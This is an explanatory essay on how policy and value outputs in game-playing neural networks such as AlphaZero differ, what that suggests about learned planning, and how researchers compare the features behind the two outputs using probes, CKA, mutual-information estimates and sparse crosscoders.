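# Policy and value representations in game-playing networks, and what their differences show about learned planning

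## Policy outputs, value outputs and learned planning

Many game-playing neural networks take in a position and compute two outputs that a program can use to choose a move. The policy output gives a probability to each possible move, and the value output predicts the result of the game or the reward still to come. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, has both outputs, as do many of the agents that researchers train on video games and puzzles. The two outputs can depend on different internal features for the same position. Researchers measure these differences partly to improve training and partly because they are evidence about whether a network trained only to pick good moves has learned to plan.

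### Positions, moves, rewards and values

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. The program, or agent, faces a position s (the literature says "state") and chooses a move m (an "action"). It may then receive a reward, which is a number. In many video games the agent receives rewards throughout play, but in chess and Go it receives one only at the end, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

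The return from a position is the sum of rewards from there on, with later rewards often multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from fifteen steps away and 0.84 from seventeen, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish early. AlphaZero uses no discount, so a win counts the same however long it takes.

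A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and p(m|s) is the probability that it chooses move m in position s. The value V(s) is the average return from s if the policy makes every later choice. A value is therefore always defined relative to a policy. The same chess position can be worth nearly +1 when grandmasters play it out and close to 0 when beginners do.

Policy and value are tied together by the Bellman equation. In its simplest form, with no discount and no reward on the move itself, it reads

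V(s) = Σₘ p(m|s) · V(sₘ)

where sₘ is the position after move m. Suppose the policy plays one move with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the positions they lead to have values 0.5 and −1. Then V(s) is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The general form, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) writes out, adds the immediate reward and multiplies the next value by γ. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the equation as a self-consistency condition: the true values of a policy have to satisfy it at every position.

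Games for two players need a change of sign. Programs usually record value from the point of view of whoever is to move; Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, store game results in this way. After a move it is the opponent's turn, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. So

V(s) = −Σₘ p(m|s) · V(sₘ)

and in the example the two later positions would carry the values −0.5 and +1. Anyone who checks a network's two outputs against each other and forgets the minus sign will find contradictions everywhere.

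Under perfect play, a position's value is the maximum over moves instead of the average, so the values alone determine the policy. A player with exact values could compare the positions one move ahead and choose the best, which makes the policy output redundant in principle. But a network approximates the policy and the value separately, so its outputs may not satisfy the equation that relates the true quantities.

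### Three ways to build a network with two outputs

A neural network computes in layers, and its representation of a position at a given layer is the pattern of activations that encodes the position. Designers must decide how many layers the policy and value outputs share.

The policy and value outputs can come from separate networks that share no weights. The early versions of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016, had one network for policy and another for value. For the version that played Fan Hui, DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. With separate networks, any feature that both outputs need has to be learned twice, but training to correct errors in one output doesn't change the weights that produce the other.

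AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, has a single network. A long stack of shared layers, the trunk, processes the board, and two short stacks, called heads, compute a policy and a value from the trunk's output. Silver and colleagues report that the trunk has 39 or 79 layers, depending on the version, and that the policy head adds two and the value head three. The two outputs therefore share almost all of their computation. The trunk produces 256 numbers for each point on the board, which the policy head first reduces to two numbers per point and the value head to one. Each head keeps only a small part of the information in the trunk's output, so the policy and the value may still depend on different features.

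Some algorithms separate policy and value only partially. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) describe the main example, Phasic Policy Gradient, in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. Policy and value have separate networks, but the policy network also has an extra value head. Ordinary training stops periodically for an auxiliary phase, in which the algorithm fits this head to value targets while a penalty keeps the policy close to what it was before the phase. This brings information about value into the policy's representation on a schedule the designers control. In another version, with a single trunk shared by policy and value, the algorithm prevents the value error from changing the trunk except during the auxiliary phase.

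### How AlphaZero trains its two outputs

During AlphaZero's training, a tree search uses the network's policy and value outputs to choose each move. The search is a program outside the network that tries out sequences of moves. The network then learns from the search results and the outcome of the game. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) give the program the rules of the game and start the network from random weights.

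At each position of a training game the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation walks down a growing tree of positions. For every move in the tree the program keeps a prior probability P from the policy output, a count N of how often simulations have taken the move, and the average value Q of the positions they reached through it. At each step of the walk the program takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

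U(s,m) = c · P(s,m) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,m))

The sum runs over all moves b from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. If the policy output gives a move a high probability, its U is large at first and shrinks as the search visits that move more often. The search therefore follows the policy output at first and later follows the averages, which come from the value output.

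When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies the priors for the moves from that position. The program passes the value output back up the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts at the position where the search began into search probabilities π, draws a move from them and plays it. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, and the program stores every position from the game with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move.

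Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value output. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. The second term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy output p equals the search probabilities. With two legal moves and search probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a policy of 0.5 and 0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, and a perfect match gives 0.33. The last term, regularisation, penalises large weights. For chess, DeepMind repeated the update 700,000 times, on batches of 4,096 positions drawn from 44 million games.

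The policy target summarizes hundreds of evaluations of future positions, made specifically for the current position. The value target is a single number that is the same (up to sign) for every position in the game, however many blunders came later. The outputs affect each other through the search program, because value estimates influence the visit counts, which become the policy's target. This influence does not depend on any connection between the two heads.

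Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* that no term in the training loss compares p with v, so the policy output can put most of its probability on a winning move while the value output predicts defeat. Training does encourage agreement indirectly. The results z come from games whose moves the program drew from π, so if both outputs fitted their targets perfectly, they would also satisfy the Bellman equation, apart from discrepancies caused by the network changing during training. Because this agreement depends on accuracy, nothing else keeps the outputs consistent in positions that training seldom visits, where accuracy is poor.

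### Actor and critic without a search

Most reinforcement-learning agents have no tree search. In the common actor-critic design the policy output goes by the name of actor and the value output by the name of critic, and the critic's estimates enter the actor's updates directly. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, who trained agents on puzzles such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, write the update as

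(g − v(s)) · ∇ log p(a|s)

Here a is the action the agent took, g is the return that followed, and the gradient ∇ log p(a|s) is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. If the critic predicted 0.4 and the return was 1, the difference is +0.6 and the update makes the action more likely. A return of 0.1 would make it less likely. The critic's prediction serves as a baseline, so an action isn't reinforced just because the agent started in an easy position where a high return was expected.

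In practice g is rarely a complete return. Guez and colleagues, like most practitioners, add up the real rewards for a limited number of steps and use the critic's estimate for the rest, so the critic's errors affect the actor's training. Garcin and colleagues report that a critic with its own network tends to bias the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's prediction task easier.

An AlphaZero policy learns, for each position, a distribution over moves that a search has already compared. The actor in an actor-critic agent learns from the single action it took and the outcome, without a simulator or a stronger player to copy. This difference affects how much finding planning in a network would prove. If the network learned from search results, its training targets came from planning throughout. If an actor-critic agent plans, it must have learned the procedure from rewards alone.

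### Learned planning, outside search and heuristics

Learned planning means choosing actions by representing and evaluating their future consequences, using a procedure that the network acquired in training rather than one programmed into it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into three conditions that researchers can check separately. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Look-ahead is a weaker notion that requires only that a network represent future moves and use them to choose the present one, even if it follows a single line of play and weighs no alternatives.

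Some game-playing systems plan with a search program outside the network, and this planning is easily mistaken for the network's own. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone, playing whichever move had the highest probability, reached 3,055. A gap of 200 points already means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. The extra strength comes from a search algorithm that people wrote, so it is no evidence about what happens inside the network. Studies of learned planning therefore switch the search off and examine the network by itself. The distinction is somewhat less clear for MuZero, a later DeepMind system, because it learns its own model of the game and then runs a hand-written search over it.

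Heuristics are harder to rule out. A heuristic links features of the current position to a good move without representing anything that comes later. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could recommend forks from the arrangement of the pieces alone. With a very large number of such rules, it might play very well. Training on search results adds to the ambiguity because it rewards the network for matching the results of look-ahead, however it does so. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, found that MuZero's policy output played Atari video games well with almost no search, and suggested that it had internalised the benefits of search. That may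 be so, but stored patterns would produce the same scores as internal look-ahead.

Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They prefer to define planning by its effects: an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. This definition is reasonable for someone who wants capable agents, but it is less useful for finding where in a network planning happens, because it describes only the agent's behaviour.

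### Evidence that would tell planning from heuristics

Improvement with extra thinking time is probably the most telling behavioural sign of planning. Guez and colleagues let their Sokoban agent compute for additional steps before its first move, and it solved considerably more levels. A fixed table of patterns would not benefit from the extra steps. However, a network that passes information around the board step by step might use them only to finish recognising a complicated pattern, and Bush and colleagues accept that planning-like behaviour can have causes other than planning.

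Researchers therefore examine the network's activations, with a test for each of their conditions for planning. First, they should be able to predict the agent's future actions more accurately from the activations than from the board alone. Second, the encoded plan should change when it leads to a bad outcome, for instance when a box's route turns out to be blocked. Third, overwriting the encoded plan should change the agent's behaviour to match. The first test is weak evidence by itself, because a network can encode information about a later move without using it. In a familiar chess sacrifice, for example, the first move nearly implies the follow-up, so a network could encode the follow-up merely by recognising the sacrifice. Overwriting the plan addresses this objection, but it doesn't show whether the network compared that plan with any other.

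The choice of positions also matters, so Jenner and colleagues kept only chess puzzles that a weaker network fails, reasoning that shallow heuristics should fail on them too. Even so, a follow-up on the same chess engine, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), could not settle whether the engine's behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The heuristic explanation becomes less plausible as plans get longer. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a representation that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. It is difficult to see how a store of local patterns would produce that.

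The value output seems most useful for testing the evaluation condition, because it is the only part of the network that designers explicitly train to evaluate positions. If the policy output depended on the same features, that would be only weak evidence that the network chooses moves by their expected results. The value output rates the current position, whereas a planner needs to rate future positions, which the network never receives as input. A network could compute those ratings in its middle layers and use them to pick a move without the value output reflecting them. It could also draw both outputs from shared features, such as which pieces are under attack, without considering any future position.

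## Why the two outputs can need different features

A policy output must distinguish positions that call for different moves, while a value output must distinguish positions that lead to different results. Features that are enough for one task may be useless for the other, as a game with only four positions can show.

### An example with four positions

Suppose there are two possible moves, a and b. In position 1 the best move is a, and the player to move usually wins. In position 2 the best move is also a, but the player usually loses. In positions 3 and 4 the best move is b, and the player usually wins from 3 and loses from 4. (The losses are only usual, so the choice of move still matters in a bad position.)

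The policy output needs one bit of information to separate positions {1, 2} from {3, 4}. The value output also needs one bit, but to separate {1, 3} from {2, 4}. A trunk that serves both outputs has to distinguish all four positions, which takes two bits.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, call one grouping finer than another if any two positions it puts together are also together in the other. Neither grouping is finer here, because the policy's merges positions 1 and 2, which the value output must separate, and the value's merges 1 and 3, which the policy output must separate. If the four positions are equally common, knowing the best move doesn't help you predict the result.

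In real games, the best move and the result are usually correlated. Suppose positions 1 and 4 each make up 40% of cases and positions 2 and 3 each make up 10%. The trunk then needs only 1.72 bits on average, because the best move helps predict the result. The difference of 0.28 bits is the mutual information between move and result, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

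Video games provide less artificial examples. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the openings of two levels of the game Ninja. The agent should move right in both, but a standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the reward of 10 comes only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the openings would be worth 7.9 and 6.1. The agent can't see the rest of the level, so to predict these values it has to recognise which level it is in, perhaps from the background colour, even though it doesn't need this information to choose its move.

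Garcin and colleagues give an example in which the critic's features are not enough for a good policy. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. For an agent that makes no mistakes, the value depends only on how many parts are left, so the most compressed representation that predicts value perfectly leaves out whether the current part is defective. An actor with only this representation could do no better than reject every part.

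These arguments show that each output could discard some information, but not that it does so in a trained network. A trunk as large as AlphaGo Zero's has ample room for features that only one output uses, and training does not require either output to use as little information as possible. Garcin and colleagues did, however, measure this kind of specialisation in video-game agents with separate actor and critic networks.

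Discarding the value can also cause problems for a network that plans. Suppose that, in a one-player version of the game, one move leads to position 1 and another to position 2. A planner that groups positions by their best move cannot tell these two apart, although one usually leads to a win and the other to a loss. Walsh and colleagues show the problem in a small grid world where the best action depended on only one coordinate. Standard planning with that coordinate alone produced a suboptimal policy. Planning worked once the representation kept both coordinates, which it needed to preserve the best action and its value. So even if the policy output needs no information about the value of the present position, the computation that produces it may need information about the values of later ones.

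### Getting a move from values

When a player chooses by comparing the values of the next positions, the best move in a two-player game is the one whose resulting position has the lowest value for the opponent:

best move = argminₘ V(sₘ)

If a player's three moves lead to positions worth −0.4, 0.1 and 0.7 to the opponent, the first move is best, and under perfect play the current position is worth 0.4 to the player. That value implies that some move achieves it but doesn't identify which one.

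The comparison requires knowledge of the rules, because the player must know which position each move leads to. An action value Q(s,m), which is the value of playing m in s and continuing well, removes this requirement. The lecture notes *ADP notes* point out that getting a policy from action values is easier, since the player only compares the numbers for the current position. Getting a value from a policy takes much more work, because in general a player who has only a policy and the rules must play the game out, perhaps many times, to learn how good the position is.

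A network that rated every move could use those ratings to produce both outputs. The value output could be the highest rating, and the policy output could be the move with that rating. The value output would then not show which move was best, and the policy output would not show how high its rating was. The two outputs could therefore end up with different features even though one computation produced both.

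The policy also needs only the differences between the ratings. Dayan and Singh made this point in 1995 about mazes with a penalty for each step. In these mazes, an action's advantage (how much better or worse it is than following the current policy) is typically −1, 0 or 1, while the values range up to the maximum distance to the goal. They expected advantages to be easier for a neural network to represent.

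### The training targets differ too

AlphaZero's policy output is trained on a separate search for every position, but its value output gets only one independent result per game. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that having so few independent results can slow the value output's training.

The results are also noisy. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, describes them as an unbiased but high-variance target. Suppose a player wins from some position 60% of the time and loses otherwise. The position's value is 0.2, but every result is +1 or −1, so even a perfect prediction is wrong by at least 0.8. Estimating the true value requires averaging over many games, and most chess positions never recur, so the network has to average over positions it represents as similar. This probably favours broad features in the value output,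 such as material or king safety, though I would be cautious about predicting features from it. The policy output can learn from the search probabilities about details that matter in only one position.

This difference is a design choice. *A0C* replaces the game result with a value estimate from the search, so both targets come from the same evaluations of future positions.

### Which function is simpler?

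Before anyone looked inside these networks, several theorists asked how large a network must be to represent a good policy or an accurate value function. *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function* (Anderson, 2000) describes a task with 13 states in a row and a goal at the far end. Action A moves the agent towards the goal in states 1 to 4, and action B does so from state 5 onwards. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except that the penalties for arriving in states 8, 9 and 10 are 7, 6 and 5.

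The best policy switches actions once, between states 4 and 5, and a network with a single hidden unit can represent one switch. The action values also change steeply around states 8 to 10, and Anderson argued informally that the network needs at least one more unit to represent this. When a one-unit network learned action values, it reached a nearly optimal policy after 33,000 trials. By trial 43,150 it fitted the steep change better, but this had moved the switch, so it chose the wrong action in states 5 and 6. It kept alternating between the two solutions. A network of the same size that learned the policy directly stayed close to the optimum. Adding a second hidden unit largely fixed the problem for the network that learned action values.

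Anderson disclaimed any general conclusion, but suggested that an optimal value function is probably at least as complex as the optimal policy, because it must represent both where the best action changes and how value varies between those boundaries. This is plausible for action values, which determine the best move, but it fails for the value of a position, which is what a value output predicts. In a set of chess puzzles where the player to move can always force a win, the correct value is always +1, so a constant value output would be perfect, even though the winning move is different in every puzzle.

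A policy can also be far more complex than the rules of the environment. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step shifts the digits one place to the left, and the reward is roughly the digit about to drop off. One of the two actions also adds a tiny amount, 2⁻ᴴ, which in effect flips a digit that reaches the front about H steps later. The agent should use this action exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

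The rules are simple. For each action, a graph of the next state against the present one has at most three straight pieces. But the best policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or 2,048 when H is 10, and the optimal value function is a fractal. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy built from straight pieces needs exponentially many of them to earn even 92% of the optimal reward, so a network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide. Planning reduces the number of pieces needed. If a program uses the rules to look k steps ahead and then applies an action-value function, that function needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces, or 256 when H is 10 and k is 3.

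A network might therefore learn to plan because, in some environments, applying simple rules repeatedly takes a much smaller network than storing the answers. It is less clear how common such environments are. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 environments at random, and 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. But they found no realistic environment where a sufficiently large network could not represent the optimal action values. A deep network could carry out the repeated updates in its layers, as value iteration networks do by design, but Dong and colleagues' attempts to train such a network did not work well even on a toy problem.

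*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) describes a task in which the policy is easy to compute but the value is hard. The state is a logic circuit whose gates have unknown outputs. A move computes one gate, provided its inputs are known, and the player earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. Choosing moves is easy because the player can keep picking gates whose inputs are known. Predicting the reward from the start requires working out the whole circuit's output, which is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. In another task, the player first chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and trying to satisfy a logical formula for a reward of 1. The best first move depends on whether the formula has a solution, so the policy and value are both hard to compute, although the rules are simple.

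The claim that small networks with few layers cannot compute these hard functions depends on unproved conjectures about complexity. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had earlier found a gap in complexity between rules and values, but Feng and Zhong note that a network with few layers could still represent those values. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025), by contrast, constructs networks that approximate action values without the exponential growth in size that often comes with many dimensions. So neither policy nor value seems to be harder in general. Feng and Zhong's order (rules easiest, then policy, then value) holds for the environments they built, but the chess puzzles above reverse the order of policy and value.

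### One chess architecture, three training targets

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared policy and value targets on the same chess architecture. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to annotate positions from human games on the website Lichess, allowing 50 milliseconds per evaluation. They then trained separate transformers, each with about 9 million parameters, to predict the value of a position, the value of each legal move, or Stockfish's best move. None of the networks used tree search when playing.

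| Training target | How the player chooses a move | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | Rates each legal move and takes the highest | +492 | +252 |
| State values | Rates the position after each legal move and takes the worst for the opponent | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | Takes the most probable move | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network got about 30 times as many training examples from the same games, because each legal move in a position supplied one. When all three networks had 40 million examples, its lead over the state-value network disappeared. Both still outperformed the best-move network, by a margin equivalent to scoring about four of every five points against it.

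Ruoss and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the labels, because a best-move label gives no information about how good the alternatives were. They suspected that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but did not test this. The best-move player also runs its network only once, while the state-value player uses the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move and runs its network on each one. This gives the state-value player a one-move search from outside the network. The gap therefore does not show that chess values are easier to learn than chess moves.

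Their results for AlphaZero suggest that better labels would not remove the whole gap. AlphaZero's policy output learned from full search probabilities, and it scored 1,777 by itself in their tournament. A player that used only AlphaZero's value output to compare the next positions scored 1,992. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that builds on AlphaZero, the scores were closer, at 2,292 for policy and 2,418 for value. I think comparing the next positions itself adds a good deal of playing strength.

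Without search, a larger action-value network with 270 million parameters reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues report that ChessFormer, a similarly sized transformer that the Leela Chess Zero team published the same year, was stronger than their network and needed less computation.

### Four accounts of what a network may do

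Strong play without a search program leaves open what happens inside the network, and so does a difference in features between the outputs. Consider a chess position in which White can sacrifice the queen and give mate two moves later. A network that recommends the sacrifice might work in any of four ways:

- Shared look-ahead: the network represents the line that ends in mate, and both outputs use it.
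- Policy-only look-ahead: the network represents the line and uses it to choose the sacrifice, but the value output relies on other features, such as material.
- Values first: the network estimates the values of the positions that various moves lead to, and the policy output compares them.
- No look-ahead: both outputs respond to features of the present position, such as an exposed king.

Three kinds of experiment can help distinguish these accounts. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to extract a given fact, such as the mating move, from the network's activations. They can use activation patching, in which they replace some activations with those from another position, such as one where the mate fails, and measure how the outputs change. They can also test the network on unfamiliar positions. The predictions below are inferences from the accounts.

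| Account | Patching | Probing | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared look-ahead | Removing the mating move makes the sacrifice less probable and the predicted result worse | Probes find the mating move in activations that both outputs use | Both outputs tend to succeed or fail on the same positions |
| Policy-only look-ahead | Removing the mating move makes the sacrifice less probable but hardly changes the predicted result | Probes find the mating move in activations that the policy output uses | The policy output finds some sacrifices that the value output scores as losing |
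| Values first | Raising the estimate for one move makes that move more probable and its rivals less so | Probes find estimates for several moves, including rejected ones, before the layer where the choice emerges | Wrong moves follow from wrong estimates |
| No look-ahead | Removing information about the mating move has no effect once features of the present position are held fixed | Probes may find the mating move, but only as well as features of the present position predict it | Both outputs fail when a familiar pattern is present but a distant piece prevents the mate |

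In a network with a shared trunk, probing is a poor way to tell whether both outputs use look-ahead or only the policy does. The trunk would represent the mating move in both cases, and only patching would show whether the value output depends on it. Researchers would have to choose positions carefully, because if White is already a rook ahead, the value output may predict a win with or without the mate. Patching would then wrongly suggest that the value output doesn't depend on look-ahead.

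A network that computes move values first can be hard to distinguish from one whose two outputs share a look-ahead, because lowering the estimate for the best move might change both outputs in either case. Changing the estimate for a rejected move is a more informative test. If the network chooses by comparing values, raising that estimate above the rest should make the policy output switch to that move. A network that follows only one line has no estimates for the moves it rejects.

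The hardest claim to establish is that a network does not look ahead. Patching may have no effect because the researchers chose the wrong layer, or because the network holds the same information elsewhere. Poor results on unfamiliar positions are also ambiguous. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest main network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, and its rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. A network that relied on familiar patterns would lose strength, but so would one that looked ahead correctly and then misjudged the unfamiliar positions it reached.

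## How the features behind two outputs are compared

If the policy and value outputs come from separate networks, researchers can run both networks on the same positions and compare their activations. A shared trunk has only one set of activations, so researchers have to compare which parts of it each head uses. Researchers can also compare the outputs alone, such as by measuring how far the policy departs from the moves with the best value estimates, or by checking a position's value against the values of the positions one move later. These checks can reveal a contradiction but not the features behind it.

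### Probes on separate networks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an actor and a critic both encode that a king is in check. The researcher runs both networks on a few thousand positions, records the activations at a chosen layer and labels each position "check" or "no check". The researcher then trains one probe to predict the label from the actor's activations and another to predict it from the critic's, and tests both probes on positions not used in training.

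If half of the test positions contain a check, probe accuracies of 95% for the actor and 60% for the critic would suggest that the actor encodes checks much more clearly. If only 5% contain one, a probe can reach 95% accuracy by always answering "no check", so the actor's score would not be evidence that it encodes checks.

A probe can find only facts that someone thought to label, and only in a form the probe can use. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can miss a fact that depends on how two activations combine. Jenner and colleagues looked for later moves in a chess network with a bilinear probe, which multiplies activations from one square by activations from another. They copied this form from a calculation they had already found in the network.

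More flexible probes have the opposite weakness, because a large probe could learn to work out checks from the locations of the pieces even if the critic never does. The probe's accuracy would then reflect its own calculation. An actor and a critic should therefore get probes of the same form and size, trained on the same positions.

### Similarity indices

A similarity index compares two sets of activations without any labels. The usual choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table of the actor's activations, with a row for each position and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the critic. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the linear version of the index is

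CKA(X,Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. XᵀY records how strongly each actor unit varies together with each critic unit, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. CKA is also a cosine between two tables of similarities between positions, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It is high when positions that look alike to one network also look alike to the other. The two networks don't need the same number of units.

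Suppose that, in the earlier example with four positions, the actor has a single unit for the best move, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1), and the critic has a single unit for the result, with activations (1, −1, 1, −1). The CKA is 0. If the actor also has a copy of the critic's unit, the CKA rises to only 0.71, although the actor now encodes everything the critic does. Tripling the best-move unit's activations then lowers the CKA to 0.11, because the unit with the largest activations dominates the index, even though the actor has lost no information.

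CKA is designed to be sensitive to some linear transformations. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that rotating the activations or rescaling them all equally leaves CKA unchanged, but some other invertible linear transformations change it. Kornblith and colleagues showed that an index unaffected by any invertible linear transformation cannot measure meaningful similarity between representations with more dimensions than data points. With that many units, a linear transformation can generally turn one network's activations into the other's, even if the networks are unrelated.

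CKA can also substantially overestimate similarity when there are many dimensions and few samples, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found. For two unrelated networks with d independent random units each, a short calculation gives an expected CKA of about d/(n + d) on n positions. With 256 units, that is 0.72 on 100 positions and 0.06 on 4,096. Real units are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller, and some versions of the index correct for it.

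A few unusual positions can make similar representations look different. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports experiments in which two sets of activations were identical on 98% of the data points, but large enough changes to the other 2% drove CKA to nearly zero. A few strange endgames with very large activations might similarly lower the CKA between an actor and a critic.

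Researchers have used CKA on reinforcement-learning agents, though apparently not yet to compare an actor with its critic. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) compared the networks of several agents with a deep Q-network, which learns action values, and warned that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. An actor-critic comparison would also need a baseline, because a score of 0.6 would mean little if two actors that started from different random weights also scored 0.6 with each other. Even a reliable score would not show which features the networks share.

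### Mutual information from nearest neighbours

The mutual information between a representation and a chosen fact does not depend on whether a linear probe could extract the fact. Calculating it exactly would require the probability of every combination of activations, which is infeasible for hundreds of units. Garcin and colleagues instead estimated it from distances between positions, using a method that Kraskov and colleagues published in 2004 and Ross extended to categorical facts in 2014.

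Suppose the fact is the best move. For each position, the estimator finds the k-th nearest position with the same best move, measuring distance between activations. It then counts how many positions of any kind lie within that distance. If N is the total number of positions, N_y the number with that best move and m the count, the estimate is approximately the average of

log₂( (N · k) / (N_y · m) )

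For example, suppose a sample has 2,000 positions, half with best move a and half with b, and k is 3. If positions with the same best move always lie closest together, m is 3 and the estimate is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common moves. If the activations contain no information about the best move, about half of any position's neighbours have the other move, so m is around 6 and the estimate is 0. The exact formula replaces the logarithms with a related function that corrects for small counts. For a continuous quantity such as the return, the method compares neighbours in the activations and in the returns.

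Garcin and colleagues used k = 3 and Euclidean distance on 4,096 time steps, and report that other choices gave broadly the same results. They applied the estimator to four information quantities, but its estimates were sometimes too low for high-dimensional data. A representation is a function of what the agent observes, so it can't contain more information about anything than the observation does. Some estimates implied that it did, because the estimator had undercounted the information in the observation, a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. Garcin and colleagues therefore capped the ratio of the representation's estimate to the observation's at 1, so a ratio of 1 could mean either that the representation kept all the relevant information or that the estimator undercounted what was in the observation.

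The ratio is useful because agents with different networks also play differently. If one agent visits positions whose values are easy to tell apart, its representation will seem to hold more information about value even if the network is no better at extracting it. Dividing by the information available in the observations corrects for this, at least roughly.

The estimates reflect how a network arranges information as well as how much it keeps. A network without random noise usually gives different activations for different images, so strictly speaking it loses very little information. If the estimate for value is lower for an actor than for a critic, this is probably because positions with similar values lie further apart in the actor's activations. Unlike true mutual information, the estimates also depend on the scale of individual units, because units with large activations contribute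 more to the measured distances.

### Sparse crosscoders

A sparse crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for several models and estimates how much each feature contributes to each model. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. With activations a₁ and a₂ from two models on the same input, a crosscoder computes

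f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

â₁ = D₁f + c₁ and â₂ = D₂f + c₂

The encoder matrices E₁ and E₂ combine both models' activations into a single list f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder matrices D₁ and D₂ turn this list back into an approximation of each model's activations. Training minimises

‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + β Σₖ fₖ (‖D₁ₖ‖ + ‖D₂ₖ‖)

where D₁ₖ is the direction in which feature k changes the first model's activations. The last term penalises active features, so the crosscoder learns to use few of them at once. The share ‖D₂ₖ‖ / (‖D₁ₖ‖ + ‖D₂ₖ‖) is near 1 for a feature that belongs to the second model, near 0 for one that belongs to the first and near 0.5 for a shared feature.

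Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare language models. They trained one copy of a base model to imitate worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning on the same data, then fitted a single crosscoder to the base model and both copies. The imitation-trained copy had many new features that belonged almost entirely to it, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer and mostly kept the base model's features.

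They also looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on questions that it answered correctly and the base model did not. Setting 50 such features to zero turned more than 40% of these correct answers into wrong ones on two of the five benchmarks. That suggests the features matter, but since the model had answered all of these questions correctly, any sufficiently disruptive change would have lowered its score. The figure is more informative when compared with the effect of removing 50 other features of similar strength.

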